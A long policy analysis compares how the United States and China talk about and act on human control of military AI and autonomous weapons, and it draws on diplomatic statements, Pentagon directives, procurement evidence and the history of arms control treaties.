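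Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, mentions China and Iran alongside the European and NATO states when describing what governments wanted. Other press reports also put China among the governments open to a protocol. China's delegate was more cautious at the preparatory meeting in September, supporting the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW. The delegate also hoped for "a mutually acceptable mandate", which is the only kind the CCW can adopt because it works by consensus.

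In October 2025 China made consensus on how to characterise the weapons and on scope its condition for negotiating a treaty. By September 2026 the expert group had agreed on a characterisation, with China's approval. If that was the missing condition, China could have said in its September statement that the time to negotiate had come, but it did not. It has neither blocked a treaty nor called for negotiations to begin. As long as Russia and the United States are willing to object in public, China can look open to a treaty without deciding whether it wants one.

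### Lima

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments would talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May. The two presidents affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima on November 16, 2024.

The Lima statement is narrower than the Biden administration's 2022 promise, which covered "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision. "Informing" includes the warning systems and analysis used to alert a president to an attack. The Lima statement covers only the decision, so a president could comply with it by making the decision himself, even if he acted on a false alarm from software that nobody had checked.

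As far as outsiders know, neither country gave up a weapon or a plan at Lima. The statement was still useful because each leader publicly accepted, by name, a limit on himself. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the Seoul document, although it also called for human control in nuclear matters. Beijing evidently objected more to the forum, or to the rest of the text, than to the principle.

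According to the White House account of the meeting, the leaders also stressed the need to develop "AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner". China's 2021 position paper uses almost the same phrase, asking countries to "develop and apply" the technology that way. The Americans had adopted a Chinese formula, probably without much resistance, because the wording is hard to object to.

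### Beijing's sentence and Bessent's

In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about AI between their governments. In September they agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which CBS News reported as an AI safety channel. Both arrangements provide for communication but do not limit weapons. Yang (2026) reported in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* that, between the two meetings, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute was still urging the two countries to talk about AI in warfare.

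The Shenzhen meeting in November produced the first reported agreement between Trump and Xi on AI in military decisions generally. They published no joint text on it. The American version comes from a television interview Scott Bessent gave the next day, as reported in a story AsiaOne carried. The Chinese version that foreigners are most likely to read is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

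| | Bessent | Xinhua |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form | What the two presidents "agreed" | What Xi said both countries "should" do |
| Technology | "SI", for super intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
| What people do | They are "involved" | They have "control" |
| Where it applies | "Any military decisions", then "major military actions" | Everywhere, with no mention of military use |
| Purpose | Keeping machines from acting alone in war | Guarding against "safety risks" |

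Bessent narrowed his promise as he spoke. He first said that people should always be involved in any military decision AI makes, but in the same sentence he said AI should not be autonomous for "major" military actions. Later he said that neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

The opening version would severely limit the United States. It would require a person to take part in every military decision, including those made by a ship's gun that shoots down missiles in seconds, so the gun would have to be switched off. The final version would require no change, since no president has ever proposed to let a computer start an invasion. It also governs only the launch of an operation, so once a general has ordered one, drones could choose their own targets until it ends.

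"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which at least implies that a person can stop the machine. An officer who glances at a list of targets is involved in the strikes, and so was Donald Rumsfeld when he approved all of the fifty requests he received.

Xi's sentence is stronger on this point, since he wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", which, taken literally, covers every drone in both armies. It is weaker in almost every other respect. *Xinhua* presents it as Xi's appeal, whereas it reports that the two sides agreed to map out an action plan for their relationship. Xi also spoke of safety risks, which placed AI among the hazards that two governments manage together, like the fraud and drugs he had just mentioned.

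The silence about military use looks deliberate, because Chinese officials had already addressed the subject publicly. According to Xinhua, Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council on September 23 that people must always keep final decision-making power over military AI. He also opposed using such weapons for indiscriminate or deliberate attacks on civilians. In October, Sun Xiaobo, who heads the foreign ministry's arms control department, said that "relevant weapons systems must remain under human control", according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). If Xi had repeated either official's words to Trump, Xinhua could have reported them alongside Bessent's statement.

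Xi may have preferred a wider principle to a military one. Or Beijing may be willing to tell the whole UN that weapons need human control but reluctant to make that commitment to the United States, which it might have to fight. The published statements fit both explanations. A joint text would show which is right, and the presidents could produce one when they next meet, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

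### Whose words would cost something

Taken at face value, China has promised more than the United States. If China let people suspend every weapon at any time and left the final decision to a person, as it has promised, it could not use drones that keep fighting when the enemy jams them. The United States has made no comparable statement about conventional weapons, apart from the first half of Bessent's sentence.

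But a promise constrains a government only when others can hold it to one meaning. China has been specific only in its five criteria for unacceptable autonomous weapons, which would not require it to give up anything. It has not defined human control, published the rules its own army follows or accepted any outside check. Its most pointed demands, against absolute superiority and hegemony, would constrain the United States more than China. In the same speech in which he asked for human control, Sun accused the United States of pursuing "absolute strategic superiority".

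American statements are easy to make because they promise little. A government that declines a treaty it might not keep is at least candid, and the United States has disclosed more than China about how it reviews these weapons. That makes its failure to accept a UN text in September harder to defend. The text was nonbinding and matched the Pentagon's existing rules, so accepting it would have placed no new limits on the American army while those rules stood.

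Each country could take a step to show that it means what it has said. China could announce that its 2022 description of an acceptable weapon is a requirement for the PLA. The United States could propose that the instrument the expert group will draft in 2027 and 2028 include the deleted clauses on predictability and the review of targets.

### Law in place of tradition

Both governments appeal to the law of armed conflict, and to distinction and proportionality by name, rather than to their own moral traditions. Mencius, Mozi and the *Sima fa* do not appear in China's papers, nor does Aquinas in American statements. In September 2024 China joined the International Committee of the Red Cross, France and other countries in launching an initiative to strengthen commitment to the law of armed conflict.

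China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs advocates a "people-centered approach" to military AI. The Chinese expression for putting people at the centre appears in the *Guanzi*, a collection of ancient political writings, which says that a ruler who wants to lead the other states must begin with the people, because disorder among them endangers the state. This concern for the state's safety is closer to Sunzi's reasoning than to Mencius's. Chinese diplomats, however, use the phrase as a modern Party slogan and do not build an argument on it.

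In its papers, China also asks countries to observe "national or regional ethical norms" in developing and using these weapons. This would allow a Confucian rule in China and a different one in America, but if each country defines its own norm, neither can hold the other to it. The September draft included a clause telling every country to consider ethics when using these weapons, without specifying whose ethics. American and Russian diplomats removed the clause, and China joined the consensus on the remaining text.

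## What both armed forces are building and using

Engineers who build a drone have to decide whether it will attack after losing contact with its operator, even if diplomats have left "human control" undefined. Purchases, internal rules and battlefield practice therefore give some evidence of whether declared restraint affects what armed forces do. The United States publishes far more of this evidence than China does, so its armed forces are easier to criticise.

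### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the latest published version of Directive 3000.09. Its rule on "appropriate levels of human judgment" covers how a weapon is designed and does not require a person to approve each shot. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy.

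The directive does not define "appropriate", but its other provisions partly clarify the word. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator for instructions. Its controls must show operators what it is doing and let them switch functions on and off. Lawyers must review it, and operators must train on it.

Most autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice. The Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide whether full development can begin. The policy head, the vice chairman and the head of purchasing review the weapon again before it enters service. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles or other equipment are exempt. The directive does not cover mines or cyberweapons.

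In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior reviews but not the rule about human judgment. A section of a defense bill would require the Pentagon to report such waivers (*Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies).

The harbour guns in the earlier comparison might not need senior review, because an officer supervises them and they defend a base against boats. The swarm that hunts men who match a profile would need both approvals. It might satisfy the rule about time and area, since an officer chose the district and the twelve hours. Lawyers would be the most likely to stop it, because farmers can also match the profile.

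Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems. In Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023), Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the revision, said it was meant to make the policy clear to people inside and outside the Pentagon. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense he thought it was meant to give commanders and project managers a green light. Both can be right, since project managers can see from a clear procedure how to get a weapon approved.

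The directive requires weapons that use AI to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles, such as being able to trace how a system works and switch it off if it misbehaves. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a review of Pentagon AI projects, including some weapons that recognise targets. Eisner reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that officials acknowledged projects do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines.

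### The overdue revision

Trump's June memorandum set a 90-day deadline for updating the directive. The deadline passed on September 3, and by early December the Pentagon had not announced a new version.

The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), only hints at what will change. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and accuses America's competitors of using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It neither confirms nor withdraws the rule about human judgment. The update is supposed to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". This reason resembles the Chinese Communist Party's interest in commanding its army more than a concern for victims, but the memorandum also lists minimising harm to civilians among the benefits of AI.

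The memorandum requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. This could turn out to be demanding, since a drone that nobody can communicate with after launch would seem to fail. But a Pentagon lawyer could reply that fixing the software after the mission counts as corrective action.

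The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on June 10. The bill would write the human judgment rule and the review process into law, so a defense secretary could no longer drop them by reissuing a directive. Weapons would have to let operators intervene or take manual control, and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses.

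The same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Its bill would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that the weapons work against realistic enemies, but the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds. After such a cut, the office could struggle to test the weapons as thoroughly as the bill requires.

### A command for autonomous warfare

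The Pentagon is meanwhile reorganising to use many more of these weapons. According to CSIS, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works across the services, began in late 2025 with $225 million. The Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for the group for 2027, 240 times as much, though Congress has not yet granted the money. In July Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, also ordered the appointment of a single manager for uncrewed systems (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026).

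On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service will form its own component (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command is not yet operational. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a November 30 memo that sets October 1, 2027 as the date for an initial capability. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7. Creating the command requires legislation, but the memo's two signatories note that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

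They describe the mission as building affordable uncrewed forces quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheap ones. The one-sentence description does not mention human judgment or the law, but that is weak evidence of how the command will fight. The command is being set up by a project that Hegseth named after Agincourt, where English longbowmen defeated a larger French army in 1415. During the battle, Henry V ordered his men to kill their prisoners.

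### AI and targets in the Iran war

American forces have used AI more extensively against Iran this year than in any previous war, as Wang reports in *Could military AI use be on the agenda* (2026). They used the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, to combine intelligence from many sources and recommend operations. In March the deputy defense secretary made Maven a formal programme with long-term backing, according to CSIS.

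US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. One officer approving them all would have had about that long for each, while twenty working in parallel around the clock would have had nearly half an hour. Planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war, so the total does not show how carefully people checked them or how many Maven had proposed. The share of Maven's recommendations that officers rejected would be better evidence. If they almost never rejected one, their approval would have been as much a formality as Donald Rumsfeld's appears to have been in 2003.

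On that first day a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The *New York Times* reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had blamed outdated information about the site, which had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base. Such information would mislead a person as easily as a program, so the strike does not prove that AI was at fault. But it shows the danger of speed, because somebody with more time might have checked a newer image. Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI may select targets faster than people can verify them, as Oliverio reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

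Directive 3000.09 probably does not cover Maven, because the directive excludes systems that are not weapons, and Maven recommends targets for people to approve. If so, the most detailed American rules on autonomy do not apply to the AI that probably mattered most in the war. The law of armed conflict and the Pentagon's general principles for AI still apply.

### What China has shown, bought and fielded

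At a parade in Beijing on September 3, 2025, the Chinese army displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, large underwater drones and uncrewed aircraft. Officials said all the equipment was in active service. But the parade did not show how many of these machines the army has bought, whether its units train with them, or how much the machines do by themselves. In *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, Kania (2020) notes that nobody can tell from a weapon's appearance whether a person controls it remotely, and that China may use displays to mislead.

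Chinese manufacturers have their own reasons to exaggerate how autonomous their drones are, since they advertise what they think buyers want. According to Kania, the American defense secretary, Mark Esper, warned in 2019 that Chinese companies were advertising drones they sold in the Middle East as fully autonomous.

By 2011, the Chinese army's official dictionary defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. In 2020, Kania found no direct evidence that the army had formally fielded such a weapon, though it flew armed drones with limited autonomy and had reportedly converted old tanks for remote control or partial autonomy. Her finding is more than six years old, and the technology has changed a great deal since.

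In January 2026 Chinese state television reported a trial in which one soldier directed more than 200 drones. If he spent ten seconds approving each drone's attack, he would need more than half an hour. In a fast battle he would have to approve attacks in groups or let the drones make more of the choices themselves. The report is therefore better evidence of autonomy than the parade was, but it doesn't show that a unit is ready to use the drones in war.

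Procurement records show what the army is trying to buy. Researchers at Georgetown's CSET collected 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts that Chinese buyers awarded in 2023 and 2024. Many of the suppliers were private companies and universities outside the traditional state arms industry. The notices can show who the seller was and the product's general purpose, but rarely whether it worked or reached soldiers. Highly sensitive purchases are also less likely to appear in public records.

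Reuters used similar records, along with patents and research papers, for an October 2025 investigation into Chinese military uses of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model. The investigation described a military vehicle from the state-owned manufacturer Norinco that could carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at a university in Xi'an said their planning software had assessed 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds. The vehicle was a product on display and the software was a research result, so neither proves that the army has adopted AI for command decisions.

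Chai and Hsieh, writing at a Taiwanese defence institute, expect China to remain behind the United States in military AI in the short term, partly because of American technology controls (*The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*, 2024). They think the Chinese army will compensate by concentrating on particular kinds of operation and combining existing equipment in new ways. They also note that it, like any army, has difficulty getting old and new equipment to work together.

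Chai and Hsieh's account of Chinese thinking about the soldier's role matters more for limiting weapons. In the intelligentized warfare that Chinese officers expect, people will move from the front line to the rear and become "designers" who store their ideas about how to fight in algorithms and data. Uncrewed vehicles will then carry out the plan. On this view people still control the weapon, but before the battle, as the American word "judgment" also allows. If Chinese officers adopt this understanding of control, the two armed forces may be closer to each other than either is to the wording of Xi's promise that AI will "always" remain under human control.

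Kania knew of no Chinese counterpart to Directive 3000.09 and found that the army had released no policy on how it tests these weapons. As a party to the 1977 protocol, China must determine whether a new weapon would break international law, but it publishes little about how it does this. The United States is not a party but reviews weapons under its own published procedure. Neither country routinely publishes its detailed rules of engagement, and China has fought no major war since 1979 from which outsiders could have inferred its rules.

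### Who has held a weapon back

If declared restraint binds either country, there should be weapons that it delayed, limited or cancelled for ethical or legal reasons. The best possible American examples are weapons already in service. Tan notes that some can select and attack targets alone, but the military fields them as semi-autonomous, so only policy requires a person to choose the targets. The policy does limit how these weapons are used, but its motive is less certain because commanders also want to avoid hitting their own side. A new order could remove the limit without any change to the weapons.

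Such motives can be very practical. In the 1990s the US Navy retired a version of the Tomahawk missile that could fly beyond the horizon and search for an enemy ship. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre explains that captains were reluctant to fire it because they could not be sure the target would still be there when the missile arrived. They worried mainly about wasting an expensive weapon.

The clearest public refusal on ethical grounds came from a supplier, the American AI company Anthropic. In January 2026 the Pentagon moved to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon responded in February and March with unprecedented coercive measures against the company.

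The government has a serious argument, because an elected government answers for its wars and soldiers could die if a company disabled software they relied on. The June memorandum therefore orders agencies to ensure that no company can do this. But the dispute shows that the Pentagon wanted the law to be the only limit on how it used these models. People who think autonomous weapons are wrong even when lawful would need to find some other way to restrain their use.

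One documented Chinese limit is a 2023 commerce ministry rule that restricted exports of some drones and banned the export of other civilian drones for military use. The rule limits foreign armies' access to Chinese drones but does not restrict the Chinese army. If Chinese commanders had rejected one of their own weapons on ethical grounds, outsiders would probably not know.

### Why silence means different things

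The table compares what outsiders can learn about each country's restraint.

| Subject | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule on autonomous weapons | Public since 2012 | No known counterpart in 2020 |
| Testing policy | Public, in the same directive | None released by 2020 |
| Legal review of new weapons | Public procedure, secret results | Treaty duty, with little published on procedure |
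| Decisions on particular weapons | The Pentagon declines to comment | Secret |
| Criticism by officers | Signed articles, including dissent | Debates in the *PLA Daily*, under censorship |

The American record is not fully public either. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders can therefore read the review criteria but not the results. The June memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so part of the new policy will be secret.

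Even so, people outside the American government can attack its rules in detail. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismissed the memorandum's promises on civil liberties as lip service within days. Former officers have criticised the rules too. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who led a platoon of Army Rangers in Afghanistan, describes a firefight in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine gunners all indicated that the enemy was in one place. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

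Ramos wants AI to flag contradictions in such moments but not to decide. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to cause errors, but argues that they cannot replace human judgment in close combat. His own mistake counts against the accuracy of human judgment, but it shows what it means for somebody to answer for a decision. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, published his article while Hegseth was setting up the new command.

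The lack of reports that China has abandoned a weapon on ethical grounds is much weaker evidence that it has never done so than a similar lack would be for the United States, because outsiders are less likely to learn of Chinese decisions. As an illustration, suppose outsiders would learn of 60% of such American decisions but only 5% of Chinese ones. Someone who starts with even odds that each country has made such a decision, and then hears of none, should lower the estimate to about 29% for the United States but only to 49% for China.

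Congress's auditors can publicly report the Pentagon's failures, but the absence of a similar Chinese report does not show that Chinese projects follow their guidelines. A comparison that only counted published failures would favour whichever country published less. Secrecy also has a disadvantage for China, because it cannot get credit for restraint unless it lets others see some of it.

### Building a weapon and accepting a limit

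Spending alone cannot establish whether either government would sign a treaty. In 1983 the United States began deploying new medium-range nuclear missiles in western Europe in response to Soviet ones. Four years later the two countries agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles of that class, and by 1991 they had eliminated nearly 2,700. A government may build a weapon because it fears being the only one without it, and a mutual limit removes that fear.

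In July 2026 CSIS judged that no country had fielded a drone that could carry out a whole mission by itself, from planning its route to choosing how to strike, although Russia had come closest with its V2U. If that is right, the American and Chinese armed forces can keep a person in charge for now partly because their machines cannot yet do the whole job alone. Neither country has had to give up a working weapon of this kind, so the absence of one does not prove restraint, and their promises have not faced their hardest test.

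## Whether shared norms help rivals make and keep agreements

The 1987 treaty that removed medium-range missiles from Europe relied on inspections rather than goodwill. For thirteen years, American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet and then Russian inspectors lived outside a plant in Utah. Rivals that can check a limit by counting weapons may not need to share any ideas about right and wrong.

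### What a norm could add

A shared norm can show both sides where to stop. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argues that enemies who cannot talk freely tend to settle on limits that differ in kind from the alternatives, because each has to guess what the other will accept. "No gas" is such a limit, while "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. Negotiators who can talk face a similar problem. Someone who has asked for 60% can drop to 50% and hold firm, but if he drops to 49%, the other side will expect him to keep conceding.

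By Schelling's reasoning, "no machine may launch a nuclear weapon" is a good line because it is obvious, while "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves each army to guess what the other thinks is appropriate. A line can be obvious without being moral, like a river or the thirty-eighth parallel in Korea, two of Schelling's examples.

Norms can also help officials in arguments with their own colleagues. A diplomat who wants his country to give up a weapon usually faces generals who know far more about its military uses. He is unlikely to win an argument about those uses, but he can say that the weapon would disgrace the country.

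A norm also makes an open breach politically harder. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* finds that humanitarian norms do not always prevent controversial uses of force, but leaders who choose weapons associated with civilian harm often have to defend the choice to sceptical audiences. This effect depends on somebody noticing the breach.

A norm could help most by supporting trust where inspection is weak. If Washington believed that Chinese officers would be ashamed to use a certain weapon, it might accept less proof that they did not have it. This is also the most doubtful of a norm's possible effects, because a government that was cheating would want its rival to believe its officers would feel that shame.

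### The view that interests and inspection decide

Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control with China or Russia is impossible because both want to overturn the international order that the United States wants to preserve. Yet the Soviet Union was also dissatisfied with the existing order, and it signed and mostly kept several agreements with the United States. An analysis in War on the Rocks found that rivals have reached arms agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, but that a mutual interest is sometimes not enough.

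Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the need for monitoring can prevent rivals from reaching agreements that would benefit both. Each side needs enough access to catch the other cheating, but that access also reveals information that would help an attacker. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons, for example, learn where its defences are weak. When the access that would reassure one side would endanger the other, no agreement is possible.

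They find this problem in three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France refused general limits without inspections. The powers did limit battleships, which spies could count. Iraq obstructed inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War although it had little left to hide, because Saddam Hussein's government feared the Americans would use what they learned to overthrow it.

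Coe and Vaynman express the temptation to cheat as a formula. Leaving out a small discount for future gains, a deal without inspections can hold only if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

On the right, λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, G is what the cheater gains if it does, and k is what the attempt costs. On the left, S is the most the deal can offer the cheater above what it would get if the deal collapsed, and τ is the chance that the rival detects a programme that has not yet succeeded.

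Suppose λ is 0.2, G is 30, k is 1 and S is 10. The expected gain from cheating is then 5. If the rival has a 10% chance of detecting it, the expected loss is only 2.8, so the deal fails. The deal holds once the chance of detection reaches about 38%.

Coe and Vaynman do not include norms, but a norm could add to the cost of cheating in the formula, for example because engineers might refuse to work on the programme or leak it. If this raised the cost from 1 to 3, a 13% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating. On these invented numbers, a norm would reduce the amount of monitoring needed, but some would still be necessary.

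Governments also disagree about how much monitoring is enough. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Seismologists had not set either number, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

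### Crossbows, gas and germs

Few weapons limits have had as much shared belief behind them as the crossbow ban of 1139. The kings it addressed had the same religion and recognised the same Church, which threatened offenders with exclusion from the sacraments. Violations could be detected without inspectors because crossbow bolts are easy to recognise.

The ban failed anyway. Richard I of England employed crossbowmen against the king of France and died of a crossbow wound in 1199. Hired Genoese crossbowmen fought for France at Crécy in 1346. A ruler who obeyed the ban would have been at a disadvantage in sieges, with no assurance that his enemies would obey too. Some churchmen also came to think that the ban did not apply in a just war, and almost every ruler believed his own wars were just.

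Poison gas is better evidence that norms help, though its early history is discouraging. In 1899 the European powers agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915, near Ypres, German troops opened thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry the gas, so German officials could say that they had fired no such projectile. The other armies soon followed. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas in war by any method, and in the Second World War the European armies did not use it on the battlefield.

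Schelling's explanation for restraint in using gas relies little on morality. In a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, he says that the Geneva Protocol did not itself explain this restraint. It gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose, and the threat of a reply in kind enforced it. Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia and Japan's use of it in China support his explanation, because neither victim could reply in kind.

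Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why gas was not used on the battlefields of the Second World War. American commanders did not use it against Japanese soldiers in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, where it would have been very effective and they saw no threat of retaliation. Governments also feared gas more than firebombs, which killed far more civilians and were used without restraint. Price and Tannenwald attribute this difference to decades of condemnation of gas. They argue that this condemnation had also led armies to neglect training and equipment for gas warfare, so generals had less reason to want to use gas when war came.

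That last point is the strongest, because it shows a norm working through budgets and training long before anyone is tempted to break it. The norm was weaker once the temptation came. In *Unthinkable and Tragic*, Dolan (2013) studies a 1945 proposal by General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, to use chemical weapons against the Japanese. Dolan argues that a taboo can lose its hold on a person when it conflicts with another value he takes seriously, which in Marshall's case was the lives of American soldiers.

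Governments eventually added inspections to the norm against poison gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 with both China and the United States as members, lets international inspectors visit chemical plants.

Few weapons inspire more disgust than biological weapons, but this shared norm did not stop the Soviet Union from breaking its agreement to ban them when it expected to escape detection. It helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and signed it in April 1972. Soon afterwards it began building the largest biological weapons programme in history, hidden behind a network of civilian laboratories, and Boris Yeltsin admitted this only in 1992. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats the convention as a parallel to AI and warns that limits on military AI may bring little security without credible verification.

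### Two navies in 1972

A month after signing the germ weapons treaty, the Soviet Union signed another agreement with the United States and kept it fairly well. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped each other and their aircraft flew threateningly close, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Incidents at Sea Agreement required captains to avoid collisions, stay out of the other navy's formations and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or radar at its ships. Smith reports in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that naval staffs negotiated it in only two nine-day sessions, with little political attention.

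The American and Soviet navies had almost no political values in common. Even the trust between their delegations began with a misunderstanding, according to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016). At the first annual review, in Washington in 1973, the Soviet admiral's luggage had missed its connecting flight. When he demanded to know where it was, the American admiral said on impulse that his men were still searching it. The Soviet admiral believed him and praised his honesty for the rest of the visit.

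Incidents fell substantially in the agreement's first decade, but they did not end. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure, and the harassment stopped. Bogart (2018) notes in a review that Winkler's book lists over 300 reportable incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972.

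This success supports the view that interests and monitoring decide whether rivals make and keep agreements. Neither navy wanted to lose a ship in a game of chicken, and each could see breaches from its own ships. The reviews were also private. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler describes a stamp reading "for US-USSR eyes only", and a Soviet admiral who admitted that one of his pilots had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished.

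But the agreement applied on the high seas, and the two navies mostly agreed on where those were. According to Air University's review of Winkler's book, the rules were unclear in disputed waters. In 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships that were exercising a right of passage near the Crimean coast.

China and the United States disagree about where foreign warships may go over a much larger area than the United States and the Soviet Union did. Their 1998 agreement on maritime safety and 2014 rules for encounters at sea share much of the content of the 1972 U.S.-Soviet agreement, but Winkler thinks they have held up less well. China wants to keep foreign warships out of waters that the United States regards as international, so a close pass that American officers call dangerous may be what Chinese commanders ordered. Beijing has also broken off military contacts several times, usually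 over Taiwan.

UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* adds that much of the harassment comes from Chinese law enforcement ships and fishing boats, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover. A dispute over who has a right to be present has undermined rules that both governments accept. A rule requiring "human control" could be undermined in a similar way, because the two governments have not agreed on what the term requires.

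### When China accepted costly limits

Alastair Iain Johnston found little restraint in the Ming court's policy papers, but he later studied a period when China accepted more limits than hard-headed calculation would suggest. His *Social States* (2008) examines China's part in the Conference on Disarmament, the nuclear test ban, the CCW and a security forum of Asian states between 1980 and 2000. He wanted to know whether taking part in such bodies changes how a government behaves, apart from any reward or threat.

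*Social States* examines agreements that, in the book's view, did nothing to increase China's power relative to its rivals and in some cases restricted that power. According to a review by Ambrosetti (2010), the book uses numerical indicators of China's participation to show that the country's old suspicion of arms control had given way to activity comparable to that of other nuclear powers. To explain the change, it draws on more than 120 interviews with Chinese officials and with American, Japanese and other practitioners who had dealt with them.

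Johnston distinguishes three processes. Newcomers may copy others because they do not yet know the rules. After China joined the Conference on Disarmament in 1980, its foreign ministry built up a group of arms control experts who learned to argue technical points instead of making speeches. These experts gradually took the lead over the army and the nuclear weapons establishment in preparing China's positions. Officials may also change their conduct to win approval or avoid disgrace. Or they may be persuaded, which Johnston thinks happened in the Asian forum.

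China made its largest concessions because it feared disgrace. It signed the test ban in 1996, although it had conducted only 45 tests to the United States' more than a thousand and its army wanted to complete its nuclear programme. The same year, although its army earned money by selling mines, it accepted stricter rules in the CCW's protocol on landmines, which required mines to be detectable and, in many cases, to destroy or disable themselves. China's diplomats looked for compromises that would protect its image as a responsible great power, especially after non-Western governments had condemned its tests.

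China's participation in arms control has had limits. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the test ban. China ratified the CCW's landmine rules in 1998 but used a clause that let it put off some of them for nine years. It refused to join the Ottawa Convention, a complete ban on anti-personnel mines that campaigners and sympathetic governments had negotiated outside the CCW. The United States also stayed out.

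Ambrosetti finds the interviews and case histories more convincing than the theory. He doubts that anyone can separate concern for reputation from concern for power, because reputation brings officials resources. He also thinks Johnston has trouble ruling out that China joined these bodies to counterbalance American pressure. In another review, Foot highlights Johnston's own point that officials can conform to a group's norms without changing their beliefs.

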